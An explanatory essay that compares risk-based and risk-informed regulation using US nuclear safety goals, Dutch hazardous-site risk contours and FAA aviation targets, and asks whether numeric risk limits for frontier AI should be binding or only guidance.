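# Risk-Informed and Risk-Based Regulation: Should Risk Numbers for Frontier AI Be Guidance or Binding Limits?

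## What risk-based and risk-informed regulation mean

Risk-based regulation and risk-informed regulation are two ways for a safety authority to use a numerical estimate of how likely an accident is. In risk-based regulation, the authority bases a decision, such as whether to license a plant, on the estimate alone. In risk-informed regulation, it weighs the estimate together with fixed requirements, layers of protection and engineering judgment. Both differ from the older, deterministic approach, in which engineers must show that a design survives a set list of accidents, regardless of how likely each one is. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, defined the terms in 1999 and chose the risk-informed approach. A similar choice now arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

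### An invented licensing decision

Suppose a company asks to run a reactor with a single emergency diesel generator. The safety rules require a plant to be able to cool its core even after losing its outside power supply and then any one other piece of equipment. This plant breaks that rule because it has no backup if the generator fails to start. The company has also estimated that the plant would suffer core damage, from all causes, 9 times in 100,000 years of operation, which is within this imaginary country's limit of 10.

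A deterministic regulator refuses the license because the plant fails a fixed requirement, regardless of the estimate. A real example is Criterion 17 in the Code of Federal Regulations (*10 CFR 50 App A*), which requires US reactors to have on-site power supplies with enough independence and redundancy to perform their safety functions "assuming a single failure."

A risk-based regulator would approve the plant because its estimate of nine is below the limit of ten. That estimate already accounts for the missing generator, since the company's engineers calculated it for a plant with only one. The same regulator would reject a plant with two generators and an estimate of 11, which the deterministic regulator would approve, so neither approach is always stricter.

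The risk-informed regulator has more work to do. The estimate counts slightly in the company's favor, but a reviewer will want to know how much it would change if one of its assumptions were wrong. The lack of a backup counts against the company. The reviewer might demand a second generator, accept a portable one kept on site, or conclude after study that the plant has other ways to keep its core cool and approve it as it stands. Two competent reviewers could reach different decisions.

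### The NRC's definitions

The NRC's commissioners settled the vocabulary in March 1999, when they approved the *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation*. The white paper treats risk as the answer to three questions: What can go wrong? How likely is it? What are the consequences? The familiar formula, probability times consequences, is consistent with this definition but leaves out some of the information in the three answers. An accident that kills one person every ten years and one that kills a thousand people every ten thousand years have the same product, but few regulators would treat them alike.

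Deterministic analysis explicitly addresses two of the questions, what can go wrong and what the consequences would be. Engineers assume that certain "design-basis" accidents happen, and then show that the safety systems can prevent or limit the harm. The NRC's 2013 *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* gives the example of a complete break of the largest pipe that carries reactor coolant. The analysis does not quantify how likely such accidents are, but likelihood still plays a part because somebody had to judge which accidents belonged on the list. The commissioners described this element of probability as "implied, but unquantified." Another weakness they saw was that the traditional analyses take accidents one at a time and do not add up to a picture of the plant's safety as a whole.

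The white paper defines a risk-based approach as one in which a decision is "solely based on the numerical results of a risk assessment." The commissioners declined to endorse this approach because it would rely on risk assessments more heavily than was "currently practicable for reactors," given uncertainties such as completeness. Completeness is especially hard to judge because an assessment can only count the accidents that its makers thought of, and the result doesn't show how many they missed.

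The word "currently" limits the objection to the state of the art in 1999, so the objection would weaken as risk assessment improved. Fourteen years later, the NRC's glossary repeated the refusal and the reason, again referring to what was "currently practical." The glossary also warned that people often write "risk-based" when they mean "risk-informed," and that the two are not synonyms.

In the same passage, the commissioners added that rejecting risk-based regulation did not rule out using probabilistic calculations to show compliance with certain criteria, such as dose limits. A dose limit is a binding cap on the radiation a person may receive, so a company may use a probabilistic calculation to prove that it meets a legal maximum. The NRC saw no conflict here because it had rejected only decisions that rest solely on a risk assessment.

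The white paper places risk-informed regulation between the risk-based and purely deterministic approaches, with each decision's exact position depending on the details of the issue. The regulator considers the findings of risk assessments "together with other factors." The commissioners expected this approach to improve on deterministic practice by letting regulators consider a wider range of threats, rank them by importance, and count more kinds of equipment and action as defenses. They also expected it to let regulators quantify some of the uncertainties and test how much a result depends on its key assumptions.

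Risk findings can justify dropping a requirement that adds little safety, and they can also reveal a gap that the fixed rules never covered. The NRC's advisers on reactor safety noted in a 2005 letter that reducing backup equipment greatly increased the estimated frequency of core damage in some cases and barely changed it in others. A rule that requires backups everywhere treats those cases the same. For the imaginary plant with one generator, a risk-informed reviewer would first need to find out which kind of case it is.

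In *Risk-Informed, Performance-Based and Risk-Informed, Less-Prescriptive Regulation* (1998), NRC staff considered extending the agency's reactor framework to some 20,000 users of nuclear materials. They wrote that this framework had grown out of "a sound and extensive foundation of pertinent experience and policy." For materials, they found too little experience with the analytic methods, no stated safety goal and not enough training. They expected full probabilistic assessment to suit only a few of the uses.

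### Means or results, and whether the number binds

Discussions of this subject often conflate two separate choices. One is whether a rule prescribes means or results. A prescriptive rule specifies the equipment or procedure, such as two diesel generators. A performance-based rule specifies an outcome that can be measured or calculated and lets the company decide how to achieve it. Section 53.400 of the NRC's current reactor regulations, in the eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements*, is performance-based. It requires the plant to have design features that, together with human actions and programs, satisfy the safety criteria, but it does not list the features.

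The other choice is what role a risk estimate plays, and in particular whether the number is binding. A footnote in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) separates the two choices by contrasting prescriptive rules with performance-based ones, and deterministic rules with risk-informed ones. The NRC tends to present performance-based and risk-informed regulation together. Its current web page, *Risk Assessment in Regulation*, adds "How likely is it that something will go wrong?" and "What performance is needed?" together to the old deterministic questions. But the white paper states explicitly that a performance-based rule needs no risk assessment if the regulator sets the target using deterministic analysis and operating history.

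All four combinations are possible. The rules below are invented examples, in which "the estimate" means the expected number of core-damage accidents in 100,000 years of operation.

| | The number settles the matter | The number is one consideration |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule prescribes means** | Any reactor whose estimate is above 10 must install a second generator. | Every reactor must have two generators. Reviewers may grant an exemption after weighing the estimate with other evidence. |
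| **Rule prescribes results** | The estimate must stay below 10, by whatever design the company likes. | The core must stay cool for eight hours after outside power fails. Reviewers also compare the estimate with 10. |

Binding risk limits are not the only alternative to prescriptive rules, as the lower right-hand cell shows, though people who dislike prescriptive rules sometimes argue as if they were. Rules in the lower left-hand cell are hard to check. The NRC wanted performance-based rules to use quantities that a regulator can monitor, within a framework where missing a target is undesirable but not immediately dangerous. A pump test meets both conditions. A limit on core damage can only apply to a calculated figure, because nobody can watch a single reactor for 100,000 years, so the regulator has to trust the calculation.

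### How engineers arrive at the number

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a systematic estimate of what can go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow. As the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes it, analysts first choose the outcome they want to prevent, usually damage to the fuel in the reactor core. They list the events that could start an accident and estimate how often each occurs. For each starting event they draw an event tree, a branching diagram of how the plant responds as its systems work or fail. Fault trees then break each system down into the component failures that would disable it. Other specialists estimate how often operators make mistakes. Analysts multiply the frequency of the starting event by the probability of each branch along a path to get the frequency of that accident. They then add the frequencies of all the paths that end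 in core damage to get the total frequency of core damage.

The plant with one generator shows how this works. Say that outside power fails once in 25 years, that the generator fails on one demand in 50, and that the crew fails one time in ten to restore power before the core overheats. The frequency of this accident is

0.04 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00008 per year,

or 8 in 100,000 years. If every other path to core damage adds 1 more, the total is the company's 9. Now let the crew fail one time in eight instead of one in ten. The first figure rises to 10, the total to 11, and the plant is over the limit. A risk-based license would hang on a modest difference of opinion about how people behave in an emergency.

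If a second generator is added and the two machines fail independently, both fail on one demand in 2,500, and the total drops from 9 to about 1.2. Assuming independence is optimistic, because contaminated fuel or a flooded basement can stop both at once. If one failure in ten also disables the other machine, the chance of losing both is more than 1 in 500. Analysts pay particular attention to such shared causes because they can greatly reduce the benefit of redundancy.

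The total in this example is the core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that would damage the core. Core damage means that the fuel is damaged badly enough that radioactive material could escape from it and, if it also got out of the building, harm the public. This can happen without a meltdown. A second common measure, the large early release frequency (LERF), counts only the accidents in which a large amount of radioactive material gets out of the building before people nearby could be evacuated. LERF is lower than CDF because most reactors sit inside a containment, a steel or concrete structure built to hold in material released from the core.

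Risk estimates become less certain as they extend from equipment failures to the harm that follows. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* sets out three levels, each building on the one before: damage to the core, release from the plant, and harm to people and land. The NRC's backgrounder attributes relatively small uncertainties to the first level, which deals with well-understood equipment, and the largest to the last, which depends on factors such as wind direction. It also cautions that the results "can't be reduced to a single number," because each frequency is a range of possible values. The company's 9 would be one point in such a range, and part of the range would lie above 10. Anyone who wants to base the decision on the number alone must first choose which point to use.

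### What the number is weighed against

The main consideration that regulators weigh against the risk estimate is defense in depth, the practice of providing successive layers of protection so that safety never depends wholly on one of them. A reactor has metal cladding around its fuel, followed by a sealed cooling system, a containment structure, and an evacuation plan. The single generator violates this principle however low the estimated risk, because once outside power has failed, cooling the core depends on one machine.

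Defense in depth is hard to measure. The NRC's glossary gives no formal definition, because that would need the Commission's approval, but lists several meanings in use, from physical barriers to the single-failure rule. It also describes two schools of thought. "Structuralists" start with the layers of protection, reasoning that a plant that can withstand all the worst credible accidents is safe against any credible accident. "Rationalists" set numerical targets, use PRA to check whether the plant meets them, and then add protection to make up for what the analysis may have missed. A rationalist would ask how uncertain the 9 is before ordering a second generator, while a structuralist would order it without first asking.

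The other counterweight is safety margin, the distance between the conditions a system is expected to meet and those at which it would fail. If engineers expect the pressure inside a containment to reach 3 units in the worst design-basis accident, and the structure would burst at 8, the margin is 5. The regulator may create part of this margin by setting a legal limit below the bursting point, say at 5 units, and the designer may add the rest by keeping the expected pressure below that limit.

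According to the NRC's backgrounder, regulators can require enough safety margin and enough layers of protection to cover the uncertainty in a risk estimate, or analysts can reduce that uncertainty so that a smaller margin gives the same confidence. The case for making risk numbers decisive gets stronger as reducing the uncertainty becomes realistic.

### The question for frontier AI

Limits for frontier AI can be set on risk or on capability. A risk threshold is the maximum acceptable risk, expressed as a probability and severity of harm. For example, a limit might be that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung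 (2024) draw this distinction in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that frontier developers mostly use capabilities as a proxy for risk. Aviation and nuclear regulators, by contrast, state how likely and how severe a harm may be. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) likewise describes current AI thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. So the choice that the NRC made for reactors is still open for AI. A developer's or regulator's estimate of the harm a model could do could either decide whether the model may be trained or released, or be one piece of evidence among several.

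## The case for binding numeric limits

Supporters of binding limits worry about what people do with a risk estimate when a lot of money depends on it. They can have this worry without believing that the estimates are precise. Suppose the company has already built the imaginary reactor with one generator when new data raise its risk estimate from 9 to 11. Under a risk-informed rule, the company can accept the 11 and argue that it is tolerable in this case because the excess is small and the region needs the power. A reviewer might agree in good faith. Under a binding limit of 10, those arguments don't affect the decision, and the company has to reduce the risk or find a mistake in the calculation.

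Koessler and colleagues expect the same temptation in AI companies, which have strong incentives to argue after the fact that whatever risk they found is acceptable. Fixing a threshold beforehand removes that argument and makes it harder to commission a risk estimate and then ignore it, since the result triggers a decision. A regulator can also publish a guideline in advance, but officials can still approve an applicant who misses it. A binding limit takes away that power, so there is much less reason to pressure them.

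Because a binding limit leaves reviewers little discretion, it also treats companies equally. Reviewers who disagree about the missing generator still have to give identical plants the same answer, and the designer can work out that answer before construction starts. A company that is turned down also knows exactly what to contest in court.

Supporters of binding limits also want a legislature or regulator to set the acceptable level of risk once, openly, instead of leaving a case officer to decide it with every application. The choice involves judgments about the value of a human life and the interests of future generations, which engineers have no special authority to make. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the frequency that regulators accepted for an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.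 Engineering alone is unlikely to explain a 100,000-fold spread. Frontier AI companies currently make this choice implicitly each time they release a model.

### The Dutch limit around hazardous sites

A draft of the NRC's 2026 reactor rule contained numeric limits, but the Netherlands has had one in force since at least 2004 for sites that handle dangerous substances. It caps what Dutch law calls location-specific risk at one in a million per year. NIPV, the Dutch institute for public safety, defines this risk as the yearly chance that a person who stayed at one spot continuously and without protection would die in an accident with those substances.

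RIVM's *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL* (2026), a note from the national institute for public health and the environment, describes the calculation. An analyst enters the site's boundary, its tanks, pipes and pumps, and the relevant weather station into a program called Safeti-NL. Each piece of equipment has a short list of prescribed accidents, each with a set frequency. An ordinary storage tank has three: it bursts, it empties within ten minutes, or it leaks through a hole 10 millimeters wide. The program works out how gas, heat and blast would spread and adds up the risk at each point on a map. It then draws a line, or contour, through the points where the risk equals one in a million.

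As a hypothetical example, suppose a tank bursts five times in a million years, and one burst in ten would kill a person standing at the nearest house. Bursts then contribute 0.5 in a million per year to the risk of death there. If rapid emptying contributes 0.25 and the small leak 0.1, the total is 0.85, and the house lies outside the contour. Suppose the company then wants to add a second, identical tank beside the first. Installations at large chemical sites count together, so the risk would rise to 1.7 in a million and the house would fall inside the contour.

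For vulnerable buildings, which include ordinary housing, one in a million is a binding limit, so the authorities cannot approve the second tank as planned or new housing inside an existing contour. For less vulnerable buildings, the same figure is only a standard value. An earlier decree on transport routes, published in the official gazette (Staatsblad, 2013), required authorities to observe the limit for vulnerable buildings and take the guide value into account for less vulnerable ones. Dutch law therefore uses one number as both a binding limit and guidance, with the binding limit reserved for the places where people are hardest to protect.

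### A limit is only as firm as its calculation

The main objection to a binding limit is that it gives companies a reason to push for a lower estimate instead of an exception. The imaginary company with an estimate of 11 could hire a consultant whose slightly more optimistic assumptions about the crew bring it down to 9. Koessler and colleagues raise this objection, warning that companies could exploit the uncertainty in AI risk estimates to get the result they want, "with an added veneer of plausibility." Regulators could respond by requiring outside assessors, asking different people to estimate different steps toward a disaster, or making their own estimates. Even so, Koessler and colleagues recommend that, as long as the estimates remain unreliable, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them.

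The reply applies even to fairly good estimates, because analysts can use any freedom in the method to get under the limit. The Dutch ran into this problem. They published a handbook for such calculations in 1999, but a comparison by RIVM in 2001 found that consultancies were still getting different results. The government then sought a single program, signed a contract with the supplier DNV in 2006, and made the program and a manual compulsory in 2008. Today the law does not let analysts use other software or depart from prescribed inputs such as failure frequencies. They make their own choices, and give reasons for them, only where the manual offers options or has gaps.

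According to RIVM, this standardization was meant to reduce the differences between analysts and to move arguments about the method from individual permit applications to the national level. The case for binding limits therefore applies to the method as well as the number, since the government takes both decisions away from people who are under pressure in a particular case.

The drawback is that the result becomes partly a convention. An operator cannot enter a lower failure frequency even if its tanks are exceptionally well maintained. The method assumes flat, empty ground around the site, and it counts deaths within two or three weeks but no injuries or later cancers. It leaves out accidents that take more than a few hours to develop, on the assumption that people could evacuate. Some simplifications are cautious, such as assuming that a person stands outdoors all year with no protection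 from clothing, but others are not. The calculation places the person outside even for a gas explosion, which is deadlier indoors by the method's own figures because buildings collapse. RIVM considers the method good enough for drawing uniform zones, but not for calculating precisely what heat or gas would reach a particular address.

Some of the pressure has also shifted to the ministry. RIVM regularly updates the method with new findings that change the calculated risks, for example on how toxic a substance is. The ministry keeps some of these findings out of the compulsory version because they could disrupt land-use plans or put existing buildings in breach of the limit. RIVM advises users to take the newest findings into account anyway.

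The switch to version 9.2 of the software shows how carefully the authorities handle such changes. According to RIVM's *Consequentieonderzoek Safeti-NL versie 9.2* (2024), the supplier agreed to add no new models and to keep changes in the area inside the contours below 10 percent in test cases, except for changes caused by bug fixes. A consultancy also recalculated the risks of 59 companies with a closely related version. The contours grew for 19 of them, and in one case a vulnerable building ended up inside. The ministry then changed the compulsory software by regulation (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat*, 2024).

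A supporter of limits can fairly call this an improvement, since the bargaining happens in one place and the outcome is the same for everyone. But when the ministry holds back a finding that would raise the estimated risk, every compulsory calculation in the country omits it.

### Aviation's one in a billion

People often cite civil aviation as an example of a hard limit on catastrophe. The figure they cite, one in a billion per flight-hour, is real but does not appear in the regulation. Koessler and colleagues write that in US aviation the probability of failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed this figure. After a workshop at the AI Action Summit in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD AI Unit likewise described it as a threshold that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets.

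The regulation, which the FAA revised in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), covers failure conditions that would kill several people and usually destroy the airplane. Each one must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. The regulation defines "extremely improbable" in words, as not expected to occur during the whole operational life of all airplanes of that type.

The one-in-a-billion figure appears in an FAA advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which describes a way for manufacturers to show that they comply. The circular's contents "do not have the force and effect of law," and manufacturers may propose other methods. The figure itself is approximate ("on the order of" one in a billion), so a design with a calculated probability of three in a billion can pass, and occasionally one with a higher probability can too. Meeting the figure is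 "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance, and the FAA generally wants more than a calculation. The agency also considers it infeasible at present to assign probabilities to mistakes by crews and mechanics.

The figure also covers less than its reputation suggests, because it applies to each failure condition separately. An airplane with a hundred such conditions, each exactly at one in a billion, would have a combined risk of one in ten million per flight-hour.

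The regulation does contain some binding numbers on narrower matters. One applies to catastrophes that require two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. For any given active failure, the combined probability of the hidden failures that could join with it must not exceed 1 in 1,000. Manufacturers can control this probability. If a part fails once in 100,000 hours and mechanics check it every 100 hours, the chance of a hidden failure between checks is about 1 in 1,000. The FAA had proposed a similar limit for a much wider class of hidden failures, with exceptions where meeting it was impractical. It moved this broader limit into the circular after the avionics maker Garmin objected that it could be burdensome and others, including the Brazilian and Canadian authorities, asked for the rule to match Europe's.

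Aviation is therefore a precedent for risk-informed regulation, because it combines a numeric target used as guidance with a fixed ban on single points of failure. It also weakens one part of the case for binding limits, since manufacturers know the target in advance even though it is not law. The argument that binding limits protect against pressure still stands, because an official who accepts four in a billion as close enough to a target that is only guidance breaks no rule.

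### Proposed ceilings for AI

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose AI textbook Fortune (2026) calls one of the most authoritative, has asked for a numeric limit on catastrophic risk from AI. In remarks that PC Gamer published, he said the extinction risk humanity would accept as reasonable is closer to one in 100 million per year. Shortform (2025), summarizing a podcast interview, reports that he wants regulation comparable to the nuclear industry's, with the yearly chance of catastrophe below that figure.

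In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell argued that if people accept a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be far lower, between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that current AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow." The interview also cites company leaders' estimates of the chance that AI will cause catastrophic harm: 25 percent from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and 10 percent from Sundar Pichai of Google. Those are totals with no stated period, while Russell's ceiling is yearly. One way to arrive at his multiples is to spread a 10 percent risk over a century (about one in 1,000 per year) or a decade (about one in 100 per year).

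Russell does not treat such estimates as measurements, and says he cannot tell where many of them come from. But his argument holds even if they are far too high. If the true risk were a thousand times lower than 10 percent over a century, it would still be a hundred times above his ceiling. Because the gap is so wide, a developer would also find it very hard to prove that its risk was below the ceiling. Until someone could, a binding limit at this level would amount to a ban.

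A regulator would also have to divide the ceiling, because Russell's figure concerns the survival of humanity, while a license concerns one company or model. If ten developers shared one in 100 million equally, each would get one in a billion, and less per model if it released several. Dutch policy once limited risk to one in a million per activity and one in 100,000 for all activities together. Officials assumed that nobody was exposed to more than ten sources and checked only the limit per activity, and later law dropped the total limit. Checking only individual limits would be riskier for AI, where the number of developers and models can grow quickly.

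Finding a method for calculating the risk is harder. Participants at the AI Action Summit workshop objected that frontier AI is too new and too general for limits like those in nuclear power and aviation, and others answered that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. Dutch history partly supports the second group, because the one-in-a-million norm was in national policy by 1989, almost twenty years before the compulsory software. But the Dutch could base their method on tanks and pipes, which fail in known ways, and they left out sabotage because its probability is hard to estimate and changes with world politics. The FAA's circular also excludes sabotage from the outside events that manufacturers should consider. An AI limit with the same exclusion would not cover terrorists using a model to build a biological weapon, one of the main dangers that capability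 thresholds are meant to identify.

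## Why the US nuclear regulator declined to be bound by its own safety goals

The NRC has had a method for calculating reactor risk since 1975 and numeric safety goals since 1986. It uses the goals mainly to judge its own rules, and it has refused to use them to decide whether a particular plant gets a license. A major reason for that refusal is what happened to the first set of numbers.

### The Reactor Safety Study

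The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public but did not define the phrase. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, relied on deterministic analysis. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, nobody quantified the remaining risk, and there was no method for doing so until 1975.

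The AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to develop one. Rasmussen planned to combine fault trees with faster computers and a growing amount of operating data, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The result, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), was the first PRA of its kind.

The NRC then commissioned an outside review led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues reported their findings in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. By the NRC's account, they could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they believed its error bounds were generally greatly understated. They also found that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some sound criticism. Lewis said in a television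 interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the reviewers had commended the methodology. In a response quoted by the campaign group WISE International, the NRC said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable.

Some engineers thought the study had overstated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compared the Lewis review with two earlier ones by the industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). It estimated that the study had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12, and at worst had understated it by a factor of less than four. But it also found the study's error bars too small by a factor of 13, so the study's defenders and critics agreed that it had understated its uncertainty.

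Overconfidence in a risk estimate matters a great deal if the limit is binding. Suppose analysts estimate that a plant would have 2 core-damage accidents in 100,000 years, the limit is 10, and they say the true figure is within a factor of three of their estimate. The true figure would then be at most 6, and the regulator could approve the plant without much worry. But if the estimate could be off by a factor of 20, the true figure could be as high as 40, which is four times the limit.

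### Numeric goals after Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 revived interest in PRA. Both major investigations recommended using it more widely alongside traditional analysis, and both urged the NRC to explain more clearly how safe a reactor ought to be. Within weeks of the accident, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked for numeric goals. It accepted that engineering judgment would often be the main or only basis for a decision, but thought numbers could serve as yardsticks for that judgment.

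The committee's 1980 trial proposal was firmer than anything the NRC later adopted. For each kind of risk, it set two numbers, a goal and a higher "nonacceptance" limit. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, also proposed numeric goals, but it did not want PRA to become a licensing condition for individual plants. It thought qualitative judgment was especially important in borderline cases.

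The commissioners' 1982 draft treated probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) results as one factor among others. In 1983 they adopted a revised version for a two-year trial, during which staff could not use the goals in licensing and nobody could litigate them in the agency's hearings. Staff compared a few past decisions with the goals and found the decisions generally consistent with them, although the result depended on how staff applied the goals and treated the uncertainties.

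The final policy of August 1986 sets two qualitative goals. People living near a plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health, and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two quantitative health objectives (QHOs) support these goals. The commissioners wrote that the goals were not meant to replace the regulations or to serve as the "sole basis for licensing decisions."

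### How the NRC derived the health objectives

Both QHOs compare the risk from a nuclear plant with risks people already face. For an average person within one mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

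The background risks behind the usual figures are about 5 in 10,000 per year for accidental death and 2 in 1,000 per year for death from cancer. The objectives are therefore

0.001 × 0.0005 = 0.0000005, or 5 in 10 million per year, for prompt death, and

0.001 × 0.002 = 0.000002, or 2 in a million per year, for cancer.

If 50,000 people live within ten miles of a plant, about 100 of them die of cancer each year from causes other than the plant. Under the objective, the plant may add an average of one cancer death every ten years. The objective limits the risk to each person, not the total number of deaths, so it is the same for a plant near a large city, where the same individual risk would mean many more deaths.

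The commissioners considered 0.1 percent low enough that people living near a plant would have no special concern about it, but added that a higher figure would not necessarily be a significant risk. The objectives are therefore awkward as legal maximums, because a plant could somewhat exceed them without being dangerous.

The safety goals also leave out some kinds of harm. The 1983 version excluded sabotage because the commissioners saw no basis for measuring its risk. Neither objective covers contaminated land, so a plant could meet both and still pose a real risk of forcing people out of the surrounding towns for decades. NRC staff raised this gap in 1997, citing Chernobyl, and again in 2000, but then advised against adding a goal because the tools for predicting contamination were too weak. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, the commissioners decided to update their cost-benefit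 guidance instead of exploring a policy on property damage.

### From deaths to core damage

Checking a plant against the QHOs means estimating deaths, the least certain part of a PRA, so the NRC wanted substitutes that analysts could calculate from the plant alone. The first was a guideline suggested in the 1986 policy, that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Staff spent years trying to define "large" but gave up in 1993, when they concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the QHOs.

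The two figures that survived are a core damage frequency (CDF) of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and a large early release frequency (LERF) of 1 in 100,000. The CDF figure is the same as the imaginary country's limit of 10 in 100,000.

The LERF figure comes from the objective for prompt death. In 1997 NRC staff used existing PRAs to estimate how rare large early releases would have to be for a plant to meet that objective without undue conservatism. The arithmetic works if such a release would kill no more than one in 20 of the people within a mile:

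0.00001 × 0.05 = 0.0000005 per year.

The CDF figure is older than the QHOs. The advisory committee had proposed it in 1980, and the NRC's drafts of 1982 and 1983 included it as a guideline for core melt. Its connection to the cancer objective is a check made afterwards. At one core-damage accident in 10,000 years, the plant meets the objective if the accident gives an average person within ten miles no more than a one-in-50 chance of fatal cancer:

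0.0001 × 0.02 = 0.000002 per year.

The two working figures are also consistent with each other. If core damage happens once in 10,000 years and the containment fails early in one such accident out of ten, large early releases happen once in 100,000 years. The advisory committee liked having separate targets for preventing core damage and for containing it, because a designer could not then neglect the containment by relying on an excellent cooling system. However, these simple figures depend on the type of reactor, and the commissioners accepted that a design with a different type of containment might need different figures.

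### Numbers for judging rules, not plants

In March 1989 NRC staff sent the commissioners a plan for using the goals. The commissioners answered in June 1990 through a memorandum from the agency's secretary, *SECY-89-102* (Chilk, 1990). They told staff to use the goals to test the agency's rules. If plants that followed the rules would still miss the goals, the rules might need tightening, and if a rule added nothing, staff might drop it. The NRC would still decide case by case whether a particular plant gave adequate protection. Because PRA results were still so uncertain, the memorandum directed that "quantitative PRA objectives should not be used as licensing standards or requirements." In *Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the advisory committee's chairman called the direction "an excellent first step" (Michelson, 1990).

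The commissioners also had a legal reason for keeping the goals separate from adequate protection. The NRC must ensure adequate protection regardless of cost. To demand more of an existing plant, it must show under its Backfit Rule that the change would increase safety substantially and by enough to justify the cost. The agency had defended this distinction in court, and the commissioners wanted to keep it clear. If they had defined adequate protection as meeting the goals, a plant that narrowly missed one would have needed repairs regardless of cost. A company that met them could have argued that it already provided all the protection the law required.

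The goals instead guide staff on how far to go in requiring safety improvements. Under guidelines issued in 1995, a proposed requirement that would cut a plant's core damage frequency by at least 1 in 10,000 per year clearly counts as a substantial gain, and staff then weigh its cost. The commissioners had told staff in 1990 that they could also propose requirements whose benefits nobody could quantify.

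The NRC extended this approach beyond the safety goals in its 1995 policy statement, *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities*. The commissioners wanted PRA used more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, and in a way that complemented the deterministic rules and supported defense in depth. They repeated that the safety goals were meant for general requirements, not individual plants. One commenter asked the NRC to keep language that would let staff use the goals to excuse plants from unnecessary requirements, and another asked it to treat the goals as a minimum level of safety, but the NRC agreed to neither request.

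The distinction between applying the goals to rules and applying them to individual plants later blurred somewhat. In 1996 the advisory committee recommended deriving guidelines for individual plants from the goals, and the following year staff proposed comparing changes at a plant with the CDF and LERF figures, which were also guidelines rather than binding limits.

### Why the regulator kept the number subordinate

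The NRC worried most about what a risk assessment leaves out. In 1987 the advisory committee listed poor data, imperfect understanding of physical processes and "inevitable incompleteness" among the reasons nobody could calculate precise values of risk.

Much of the difficulty lay in quantifying how people affect safety. In 1990 all the commissioners agreed that how well a company runs its plant is vital to safety, but that it could not be quantified as other objectives could. In 1995 the NRC still considered its methods for estimating risk underdeveloped, particularly for the influence of management and for errors of commission, in which an operator does something harmful rather than failing to act. The operators at Three Mile Island made such an error when they cut back the emergency cooling water.

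A poor safety culture can also defeat several layers of defense at once. Thomas Murley, a former head of the NRC's reactor office, realized this after Chernobyl, according to the NRC's *Certified Minutes of the ACRS/ACNW Joint Subcommittee Meeting* (2000). A company that neglects one pump will probably neglect the next, so the two failures are not independent.

In 1980, such doubts had led the advisory committee to want a separate limit on large releases after a melt. Sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures made it very hard to show with high confidence that fuel would melt much less often than once in 10,000 years. Suppose an assessment finds accidents that would cause 9 melts in 100,000 years and misses others that would cause 20 more. A containment that holds nine times out of ten would cut the number of releases from 29 to about 3, because it works on the missed accidents too. The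 benefit is smaller if the missed accidents would also break the containment, as a severe earthquake might.

The commissioners also trusted the existing rules because, in their view, they had successfully protected the public. Experience gives this view only limited support. With about 100 US reactors, a CDF of 1 in 10,000 a year means one core-damage accident per century on average, so a few good decades cannot show whether the rules are about right or much too strict. The commissioners partly acknowledged this in 1990, when a sample of plants appeared to do better than the QHOs, and they wrote that this "may or may not reflect excessive conservatism in regulations."

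Deterministic rules are also incomplete. The NRC acknowledged in 1995 that any approach involves uncertainty and that PRA often reveals uncertainty that already existed. PRA handles shared causes of failure better than deterministic rules do, because it covers combinations of failures that the single-failure rule leaves out. These reasons therefore support using both methods and not letting a low risk estimate excuse a missing safety system.

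These reasons are weaker against the advisory committee's 1980 proposal, because an upper limit that a plant must meet in addition to the fixed rules would not remove any layer of protection. The NRC therefore had to rely on the argument that the estimates were too uncertain to justify refusing a plant, and on its legal view of adequate protection. The question arose again when the agency drafted its 2026 reactor rule.

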